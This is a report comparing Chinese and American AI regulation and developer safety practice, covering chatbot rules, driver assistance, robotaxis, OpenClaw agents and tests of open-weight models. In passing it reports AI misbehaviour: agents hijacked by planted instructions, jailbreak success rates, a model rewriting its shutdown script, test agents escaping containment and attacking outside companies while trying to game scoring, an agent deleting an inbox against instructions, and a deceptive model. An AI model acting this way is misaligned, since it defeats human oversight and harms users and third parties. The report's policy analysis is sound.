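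The company first tests its model against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which lists 31 risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) groups them under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and has to find 90 percent of the answers acceptable. It also checks that the model refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5 percent of those it should, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse anything near politics. The "T" in the standard's number means that it is only recommended, but companies follow it because officials judge them by it.

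The Measures also require a security assessment and registration for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase that officials apply to most public chatbots. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023. According to Singer and Sheehan, companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. They read the increase as a sign that the state trusts its ability to control models' output. More companies may also have applied, and without a count of rejections, outsiders cannot tell how strict the process is.

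Since September 2025, providers have also had to label what their systems generate with a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year, largely over these labels. After launch, providers must remove illegal output, report it to the CAC, and help inspectors who ask about their training data and algorithms.

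Regulators pay the most attention to political content. Singer and Sheehan describe special CAC teams that audit models, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions. They also suggest that the state has felt able to relax a little because a chatbot's unapproved answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen reaches only one person, while a social media post can reach millions.

Children's safety is also a high priority. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes rules for AI companions that took effect on 15 July 2026, which ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and require parental consent for users under 14. According to a University of Cologne blog, a provider must also carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when it passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active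 users.

### What changed between draft and final text

The CAC's April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules was much harsher than the final text of July. Sun and Zeng compare the two versions.

| Subject | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | "Take effective measures to improve" its quality |
| Illegal output | Prevent the model from repeating it within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it |
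| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination of the service | No fines of their own; suspension possible |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | Ban dropped |
| Promotion of the industry | Little | New articles encouraging innovation, chips and shared data |

The change to the training data rule mattered most. Developers train language models on billions of web pages that contradict one another, so no company could have guaranteed that all its training data was accurate. The draft held companies responsible for that accuracy anyway, while the final text requires an effort that an inspector can check. Removing the fines made little difference, because the largest was worth about $14,000 and the final Measures refer violations to the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws, which carry heavier fines.

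Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested amendments to the draft. Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to invited users, lobbied quietly. The final rules listed seven agencies, with the NDRC, the planning agency, second after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan quote the title of legal scholar Zhang Linghan's analysis of the episode, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

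Angela Zhang (2024), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, argues that such rules offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal support for growth. She warns that the leniency could lead to AI accidents "and even disasters". Dropping the ban on profiling fits her argument, since companies could easily have obeyed it. The new wording on training data is not evidence for her view, because it replaced a demand that companies could not meet, and regulators can drop such a demand without becoming more willing to accept harm.

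The CAC revised the rules for AI companions in a similar way, but it also made the protection of minors stricter. The December 2025 draft required a human to take over a conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The CAC dropped this requirement, which companies had said was unworkable. The final text calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, which is cheaper for a company with millions of users and probably worse for some of them.

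### Rules for AI agents

An AI agent can book a trip or edit files for its user, so it can do damage that a chatbot's words cannot. China's rules for agents are newer and much weaker than its rules for chatbots.

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the highest-ranking Chinese legal text with an article on AI safety. *AI Safety in China* treats the new article as a sign of continued policy attention, and the text supports little more than that. The article directs the state to support research, data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. It gives officials a legal basis for later rules but places no new duty on companies, because it assigns every task to the state.

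In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry, MIIT, published joint opinions on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the opinions as part of AI Plus. Much of their text promotes agents in factories, hospitals, courts and government offices. The opinions divide decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with permission, and those it may make alone, but the user keeps the final say in all three cases. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and can require registration, tests and recalls. For entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on companies to assess themselves.

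The opinions are less strict than press reports have made them sound. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, they oblige developers to get better at detecting, stopping and undoing an agent's misbehaviour. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the relevant passage is under the heading of better development tools, next to a call for research on software frameworks. The passage sets no deadline or penalty and names no company that must comply. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

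In July the national standards agency approved a project to write a mandatory standard, *Basic Requirements for the Security of Agent Applications*, according to Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026). The standard itself does not exist yet. Chinese law forbids companies to sell products or services that fail a mandatory standard, so this one would determine which agents can reach the public. The stated risks it would cover include leaked information, agents that exceed their permissions or misuse tools, and agents that drift from what the user intended. The lead drafters are a state electronics institute, the national cyber emergency centre and China Mobile, a telecoms company with its own AI business. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) describes seven national standards that are already finished, but they deal with how agents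 identify one another and work together.

The Party's cyberspace commission also wants agents to be assessed and registered. Zhao Jingwu (2026), a legal scholar writing in the state newspaper Legal Daily, quotes a new five-year plan for digital development that extends assessment and registration to agents, companion services, and large models that run on phones and other devices. Zhao warns that agents can search for software flaws and write fraudulent emails continuously, while defenders still depend on people.

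Courts can act before any of this is ready, but only after harm has occurred. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court has told judges to hold software providers liable only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, a provider owes more care the more autonomously its system acts. The court set a harsher standard for AI in a physical body, such as a robot.

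### What the law binds and what it leaves to guidance

| Harm | Binding rule | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banned political content and other illegal output | 2023 Interim Measures | Test thresholds in GB/T 45654-2025 |
| Unlabelled AI content | 2025 labelling measures | Practice guides |
| Emotional dependence and harm to minors | 2026 companion rules | |
| Misuse of personal data | Privacy and cybersecurity laws | 2026 agent opinions |
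| Agents that exceed their instructions | General law only; mandatory standard planned | 2026 agent opinions |
| Frontier models that help build weapons of mass destruction or escape control | None aimed at developers | AI Safety Governance Framework; emergency response guidelines |

No national rule in force in early December 2026 appears to require a developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks, or to hold back a model that fails. Zhang and colleagues, several of them at Chinese universities, say that current measures "primarily target content-level and security-related harms". They recommend that regulators require catastrophic risk evaluations, which suggests that regulators do not already do so.

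China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents into four levels of severity and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. CAICT, the state telecoms academy, tested 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two as high risk, partly because of how often they helped amateurs produce complete attack programs. A regulator could base a binding rule on this work, but none has yet done so.

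Ethics rules from April 2026 come closest to a check on AI development itself. The MIIT and nine other bodies require companies, universities and institutes to set up committees that review AI projects before they start. Some high-risk work also needs a further review by experts. A committee could in principle stop a dangerous training run, but a company's own committee will usually do the first review. Much also depends on supporting standards, which CAICT and another institute had only announced when AI Safety in China described the rules.

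California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Both laws are modest, because they let companies write their own plans and don't require approval before release. But unlike Chinese law, they bind developers on weapons and loss of control. On frontier models, the record since 2023 supports Drexel and Kelley's suspicion of China's many AI rules.

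A general AI law might close the gap. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that China still had no such law and that an NDRC official promised on 3 November to speed up work on one. Scholars have written three model laws. The latest, a 13-page draft from Nanjing University, would ban some uses of AI and impose duties on high-risk ones. But two state media articles in April argued that conditions were not yet right for a comprehensive law, because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

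### Driver assistance and the Xiaomi crash

Written rules show only part of a government's tolerance for risk, because much depends on what it lets companies deploy. Self-driving cars are a good test because their failures are physical and hard to miss.

Driver-assistance systems steer, brake and change lanes while a person watches the road and remains responsible. They spread quickly in China. The MIIT counted 7.76 million new passenger cars with such systems in the first seven months of 2025, about 63 percent of sales. Carmakers advertised the systems as "smart driving", and some customers used them as if the cars could drive themselves.

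On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to Xiaomi's published data, the car was steering itself at 116 kilometres an hour as it approached roadworks that closed its lane. It warned of an obstacle and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, and the car struck the barrier within about four seconds of the warning, at roughly 97 kilometres an hour. Xiaomi also said that version's automatic emergency braking didn't respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers.

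The MIIT and the market regulator had already begun to tighten the rules in late February with a notice on approvals, recalls and software updates. On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, the ministry summoned carmakers and told them to stop advertising "autonomous" or "smart" driving and stop testing unfinished software on customers. In September the market regulator announced a recall of nearly 117,000 SU7s because their driver-assistance system might not recognise or handle unusual situations on expressways. Xiaomi carried out the recall by software update. The same month, the MIIT published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance that it planned to apply from 2027, by which time millions of people will have bought these systems.

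American regulators let carmakers do much the same and were slower to correct them. The US road safety agency opened its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, which led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. In April 2024 the agency linked misuse of the system to 13 fatal crashes. California began proceedings against Tesla over the name "Autopilot" in 2022 and won a ruling in December 2025, whereas the Chinese ministry dealt with misleading names at a single meeting. The same month that China tightened its rules, the US government announced it would require fewer crash reports from carmakers.

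American reports still let outsiders look up individual crashes. China has no comparable public database for driver assistance, so nobody can compare deaths per kilometre in the two countries. Even China's total for road deaths is doubtful. For 2016, Chinese authorities reported about 58,000, while the World Health Organization estimated 256,000. If driver assistance were causing many deaths in China, foreign analysts might not know.

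The Chinese government has been more careful with cars that let the driver look away from the road. In December 2025 the MIIT approved the first two such models, one for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres an hour and the other for certain roads in Beijing at up to 80.

### Robotaxis

Cities have done most of the permitting for driverless robotaxis. Shenzhen, Wuhan and Beijing have passed their own regulations, and cities compete to host the operators. National traffic law still assumes a human driver. AI Safety in China reports that a scholar has suggested revising it, starting with assisted driving.

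Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, has run cars without safety drivers in Wuhan and Chongqing since 2022. By October 2025 it was providing about 250,000 driverless rides a week. Waymo, the largest American operator, was providing more than 400,000 a week by early 2026, so China was not clearly exposing more people to the technology than the United States was.

Baidu's and Waymo's safety figures aren't directly comparable. Baidu has said its cars average one airbag deployment every 10.14 million kilometres. Waymo says that over 127 million miles (about 204 million kilometres), its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets. Both are good results if true. Outside researchers can check Waymo's crashes against its reports to the government, but for Baidu they mostly have to rely on the company's own statements.

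Serious robotaxi failures look alike in China and the United States. In December 2025, a robotaxi from the company Hello hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, Hunan, and the local service stopped. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video.

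On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some on elevated roads with passengers inside. The police blamed a system failure and reported no injuries. Baidu had planned a fleet of 1,000 for the city. If it had that many, at least a tenth failed at once; if it had 500, at least a fifth did. Human drivers don't fail together like this, so a low crash rate per kilometre is little evidence that this kind of risk is low. In April, press reports said that national authorities had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars. San Francisco had a milder incident in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights and Waymo cars stalled at junctions across the city. Waymo voluntarily suspended its service and resumed the next day. If the reports from China are right, Beijing responded more strictly than California, though Baidu's cars had also failed without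 a power cut.

### The rush for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that an Austrian programmer, Peter Steinberger, first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps, and can read files, send emails and run commands. This broad access makes it both useful and risky. For example, an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, and the agent may follow it as though it came from the user.

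Chinese users took to OpenClaw early in 2026 and called it "raising a lobster", after its logo. The authorities reacted in this order:

- In early February, a security platform run by the MIIT warned that badly configured copies were highly exposed to attack.
- On 6 March, hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's offices in Shenzhen for free help with installation.
- The next day Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published draft measures to support companies building on OpenClaw, with equity investment of up to 10 million yuan. A high-tech zone in the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million.
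- On 10 March, the national cyber emergency centre warned of hidden instructions, malicious add-ons and accidental deletion of data. Reports followed that state agencies and banks had told staff not to install the agent on office computers.

The first central warning came a month before the local subsidies, which doesn't fit the idea that Beijing encouraged everybody and then changed its mind. Longgang's officials either hadn't noticed the warning or thought the chance to attract companies mattered more. Singer and Sheehan describe similar conduct in early 2025, when provinces hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models, partly to attract investment and look competent. The Longgang text was a draft for public comment, so it is good evidence of what the district wanted to be seen doing but weak evidence that it paid anyone. For most people, the central warnings gave advice on using OpenClaw more safely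 and did not forbid it.

Nobody has shown that the OpenClaw craze caused great harm in China. In March a national cybersecurity centre counted more than 200,000 OpenClaw installations visible on the internet worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China. China therefore had about 11 percent of the visible installations, though it has nearly a fifth of the world's internet users. The count misses copies behind home routers and does not measure losses, but it does not support the idea that Chinese users were unusually exposed.

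Americans had the same trouble with OpenClaw. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi et al., 2026) cites an AI security researcher at Meta who reported that an OpenClaw agent began deleting her inbox although she had told it to wait for approval. Meta and other American companies restricted OpenClaw's use at work. The subsidies in Longgang and Wuxi have no clear American counterpart. They are the best evidence in this episode of an unusual willingness to accept risk, but only by those two local governments.

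Geopolitechs reports that a common view among Chinese experts is that fears of runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions", when people can cap an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off. Such limits make sense for a bank, but the people who installed "lobster" agents in March 2026 did nearly the opposite, often giving a program they barely understood free access to their computers.

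### Who permits and who corrects

China makes chatbots pass an assessment before release, bans virtual partners for minors, and limits a self-driving car to 50 kilometres an hour in traffic jams. "Uniformly lax" is therefore the easiest description of its approach to reject.

Chinese regulation is better described as strict about speech and more lenient elsewhere. This explains why chatbots need approval, while office agents need only a self-assessment and a company could sell driver assistance to millions before a mandatory standard existed. But this description leaves out the rules on children and understates the state's concern about car safety. Officials acted within weeks after the Xiaomi crash and the Wuhan failure.

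China's handling of cars and AI agents best fits a pattern of permission followed by correction, with different actors behind each. Cities and companies push a technology forward because they gain investment, sales and praise, while central agencies watch, issue warnings and tighten the rules. Kai-Fu Lee described Chinese policy in similar terms, and in these two cases the corrections came faster than they had with lending websites. China did not accept more risk in these cases than the United States, which also allowed driver assistance, robotaxis and OpenClaw before it had settled rules for them and was often slower to respond.

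Correcting harm after it occurs works when somebody notices it in time. People will notice a wrecked car or a blocked ring road more readily than an agent leaking a hospital's records, and a catastrophe from a frontier model might leave no time to correct anything. The Chinese approach would have to change from correction to prevention for such catastrophes, as it already has for political speech.

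The mandatory agent standard will be an early sign of whether it can. If the final text requires agents to pass tests of whether people can interrupt them, Beijing will have put a loss-of-control risk into binding law for the first time. If those tests are in the draft but are dropped from the final version, as the harder demands on chatbots were in 2023, Angela Zhang's account of strategic leniency will look much stronger.

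## How Chinese and American developers compare on safety

China has no binding rule requiring developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks, so Chinese companies decide for themselves how careful to be. Outsiders can compare Chinese and American developers on how they test models before release, what safety policies they publish, how well their models resist misuse, and whether they can withdraw a model after release. The leading American companies do better than the Chinese ones on all four, but some other American companies do not. The leading American companies also build the models with the most dangerous abilities.

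### Tests before release

The widest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Up to 3 June, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded that evidence. Five companies, including Z.ai, also filled in a questionnaire. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
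|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese companies about 0.7. The gap between the highest and lowest American scores is larger than the gap between these averages, and Elon Musk's xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba.

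All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. The top three American companies document how they look for such abilities, let outsiders test their models, and pay people who find flaws. But the American companies' testing still has large gaps. None ran trials to measure how much its flagship model helps a person do harm, and OpenAI said it completed external testing only after its staff had used the model widely.

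An F for risk assessment mostly means that a company published little for reviewers to assess. Reviewers depend on what companies publish, so they can't distinguish a company that doesn't test from one that tests in private. DeepSeek may be in the second group. In 2025 the South China Morning Post cited an unnamed source as saying that DeepSeek had tested its models for abilities such as hacking and copying themselves, but DeepSeek hadn't published the results. Such tests may well have influenced the company's decisions, but outsiders can't check whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

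The grades for current harms depend less on documentation because they include models' results on safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta in this category and came close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Part of the Chinese companies' low overall score therefore reflects secrecy more than unsafe products.

The institute has also long campaigned on catastrophic risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence. But those are only two of the 37 indicators, and the panel included a Chinese expert, Yi Zeng of Renmin University.

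The most detailed testing published in China comes from a state-backed institute, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. With the consultancy Concordia AI, it set two thresholds for each of several dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. A model below the "yellow line" is fit for routine use. If a model falls between the yellow and red lines, its developer should add safeguards and restrict access. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend work on it or withdraw it. The laboratory has no power to make other companies follow these recommendations. In the first round of tests, in 2025, no model crossed a red line, though some were in the yellow zone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the analysis in February.

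In July 2025, CAICT, the state telecoms academy, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, according to the newsletter ChinAI. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium risk and three as low risk, and put one in its safest category. CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, so a hospital choosing a model usually can't use them to avoid the riskiest one.

### Published policies

In May 2024 Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, that defined how much risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Z.ai was working on a plan for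 existential risk. By June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, neither Z.ai nor Mistral, another signatory, had published a framework.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, made a domestic pledge through an industry alliance to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave companies a little credit for signing such commitments, though one reviewer dismissed them as "generic and used only as a reference".

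By late 2025, at least 12 companies worldwide had frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). All five American companies in the 2026 index had one, and none of the three Chinese companies did.

DeepSeek has since published a policy. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, describes the 12-page summary that DeepSeek released on 3 December 2026. DeepSeek will now decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. The policy takes its red lines from the latest version of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory. This is the best evidence so far that the voluntary Chinese framework affects what a leading developer does. The policy is too new to show whether DeepSeek would hold back a valuable model because of it.

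Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will compare the new model with the strongest available open model and the leading closed ones. This makes sense because releasing a model adds little danger if criminals can already download one just as capable. But if every developer reasons this way, each release can look like a small step from the last. On a test of writing software exploits, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in July. A rule allowing gains of up to 10 points would have permitted Kimi K3's release, and then the release of a model scoring 42 percent.

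American policies are much more detailed, but they have become less binding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Outsiders can still hold Anthropic to its loosened framework, whereas Z.ai never published the one it had promised.

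### Resistance to misuse

The US government's evaluator, CAISI, has published the most direct comparisons of how easily people can misuse Chinese and American models. In September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). The American models answered 8 percent. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

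CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Trump directed it in his AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models. The commerce secretary announced the study as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a good reason to check its results against other people's. Pelrine's *Security Stress Test*, a study by the non-profit FAR.AI, found that the safeguards of a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, failed almost every time in every area tested.

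The set-up of CAISI's study matters more than its sponsor. Developers of closed models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests and also run separate filters on what goes in and comes out. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, without those filters. This is a fair test of what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but a less fair test of how carefully DeepSeek trained the model or how safe its own website is. Still, one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights, so a developer can publish weights without training a model that complies so easily with dangerous requests.

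The best Chinese models had improved by the following summer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the 31 publicly known agent-hijacking methods worked on it. But it never refused any of 10 tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from working on exploits or attacks. Thirty requests and 10 tasks are small samples, but GLM-5.2's consistent behaviour suggests that Z.ai had trained it to recognise malicious wording more than dangerous tasks.

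Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did worse in a competitor's test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and chose the tests. A month later, the security firm Irregular, whose clients include American developers, reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and that it still trailed the leading models.

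Nearly all these testers are American or work for Americans, which makes Concordia AI's monitoring from Beijing especially useful. Concordia tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers and rates their risk in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its index combines a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards, so a weak model can get a low risk rating even if its safeguards are poor. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found low and stable risk from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. The risk ratings for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen rose and then fell, while those for xAI's Grok kept rising.

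Concordia also rated GPT and Claude as low-risk, although they were among the most capable models. This makes CAISI's findings more credible, because Concordia has no obvious reason to favour American companies. If anything, it has reasons to favour Chinese ones, since it wrote the risk framework with a Chinese laboratory and presented the new version of its monitoring platform at China's main AI conference. Later instalments, listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, were less reassuring about all developers. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that risk ratings had risen severalfold.

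### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can add a filter, ban a user or switch the model off after release. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model, Fable 5, within days of its release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public a month later, after limiting a preview to trusted partners at the government's request.

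Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor any government can do this to downloaded copies, and the developer can't see how people use them. Removing the safeguards is also cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing power.

In a November test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the developer's filters and in 12 percent with them. A downloaded copy has no such filters unless the user adds them.

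On the published evidence, Chinese developers do less testing than their American competitors before publishing model weights, which is harder to reverse than offering a model through a website. For example, a flawed model might help criminals do 5 units of harm a month. If the developer offered it only through a website and switched it off after two months, the total harm would be 10 units. If the developer had published the weights and criminals used them for two years, the total would be 120 units. A developer with the same tolerance for risk in both cases would want the chance of such a flaw to be 12 times lower before publishing the weights.

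Chinese developers have started to give selected users early access before releasing a model's weights to everyone. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and gave it first to trusted partners, according to the WIRED article *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). It also launched a service that uses the model to find flaws in a company's own code. A staged release gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tool. Anyone could download the weights by the autumn, however, and staging the release did not make that step any more reversible.

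Two Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino of the homeland security committee and John Moolenaar of the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published the House report on 20 November. It compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. Models could be harder to trace because companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products. The chairs studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer service, coding and stocktaking among the uses they found.

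These are mostly risks to American companies that come to depend on a Chinese supplier. The report's clearest example of misuse is from South Korea, where someone broke into several large banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October. The chairs cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. An attacker could have used another open model, but no developer could have cut off access to the DeepSeek model.

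### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

The commercial explanation is that a little-known company gets attention and foreign users by giving its model away. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes several strategies for turning free downloads into revenue and says some are unlikely to last. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that a visitor to Moonshot in May heard that its researchers wanted to publish weights, while its marketing staff wanted the higher income from a closed model. ByteDance releases some models openly and keeps others closed. Companies would have little reason to debate whether to publish weights if they were simply carrying out a state order.

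The Chinese state encourages developers to release open models. The five-year plan from 2021 promoted open-source software, and the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models help spread Chinese technical standards to poorer countries and widen the market for Chinese chips. In July, Xi told an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

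The House chairs go further and call open weights a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. They point to developers that use money from state funds to sell at a heavy loss, and to new licences that require some large users to negotiate terms. They also quote researchers at a state academy who recommend combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Like Di Dongsheng's essay, this quotation is weak evidence because it only shows what some scholars favour. The losses are better evidence of state support, but American start-ups also use private money to sell below cost and win customers.

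Indifference to misuse, the least flattering explanation, accounts for the weak safeguards better than for the open weights, because a company that didn't care about misuse would be just as willing to sell a closed model to criminals. Z.ai's staged release and DeepSeek's separate approvals suggest that both companies care somewhat. Commercial need probably explains why most Chinese developers began to publish weights, and state encouragement helps explain why they continue. They do so little to prepare for misuse because they give it low priority.

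If developers release models openly mainly for commercial reasons, they will close their best models as they become well known enough to charge for them. That would reduce the risk from open releases without developers becoming more cautious.

### Incidents and delays in the United States

American developers are a poor standard of caution in other respects. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in what it believed was a closed environment when the agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluator METR (2026) counted some 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 in the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the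 test was scored. Anthropic's agents had also hacked into outside companies from supposedly secure environments.

OpenAI hadn't released these agents to anyone, so a rule about public releases would not have prevented the attack. No Chinese developer has reported an incident on this scale, perhaps because Chinese agents are less capable of causing one or because Chinese companies are less willing to admit to one. The WIRED article links to a report by outside researchers that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment. Alibaba did disclose that an agent had acted without permission, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the company had dealt with the problem properly.

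American companies have also held models back. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after it failed alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model was more deceptive and worse at keeping to its permitted tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. There seems to be no public case of a Chinese developer shelving a finished flagship for safety reasons. A shortage of computing power caused the delays at Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot in late 2026.

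Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is unusual because it applies to development itself. The effect is probably small, since the AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the decision would postpone dangerous abilities by two or three days. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which could cost it more in sales than the delay.

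### Development risk and release risk

American companies at the frontier take more development risk, because new dangers appear first in the most capable models. They find out what a model can do by building it, sometimes with little warning, as OpenAI did in July. A Chinese company half a year behind can read about the incident before its own models can do the same thing. Chinese developers take more release risk, because they publish strong models with weak safeguards and can't withdraw them.

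The two kinds of risk are connected. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish. It limited access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities and open weights. Fasano and colleagues blame Z.ai's carelessness, and they are partly right. But Anthropic had shown that such a model was possible, and the House chairs say that Chinese companies used fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train on them. If the chairs are right, American development helps Chinese companies sooner reach the abilities that they then release to everyone.

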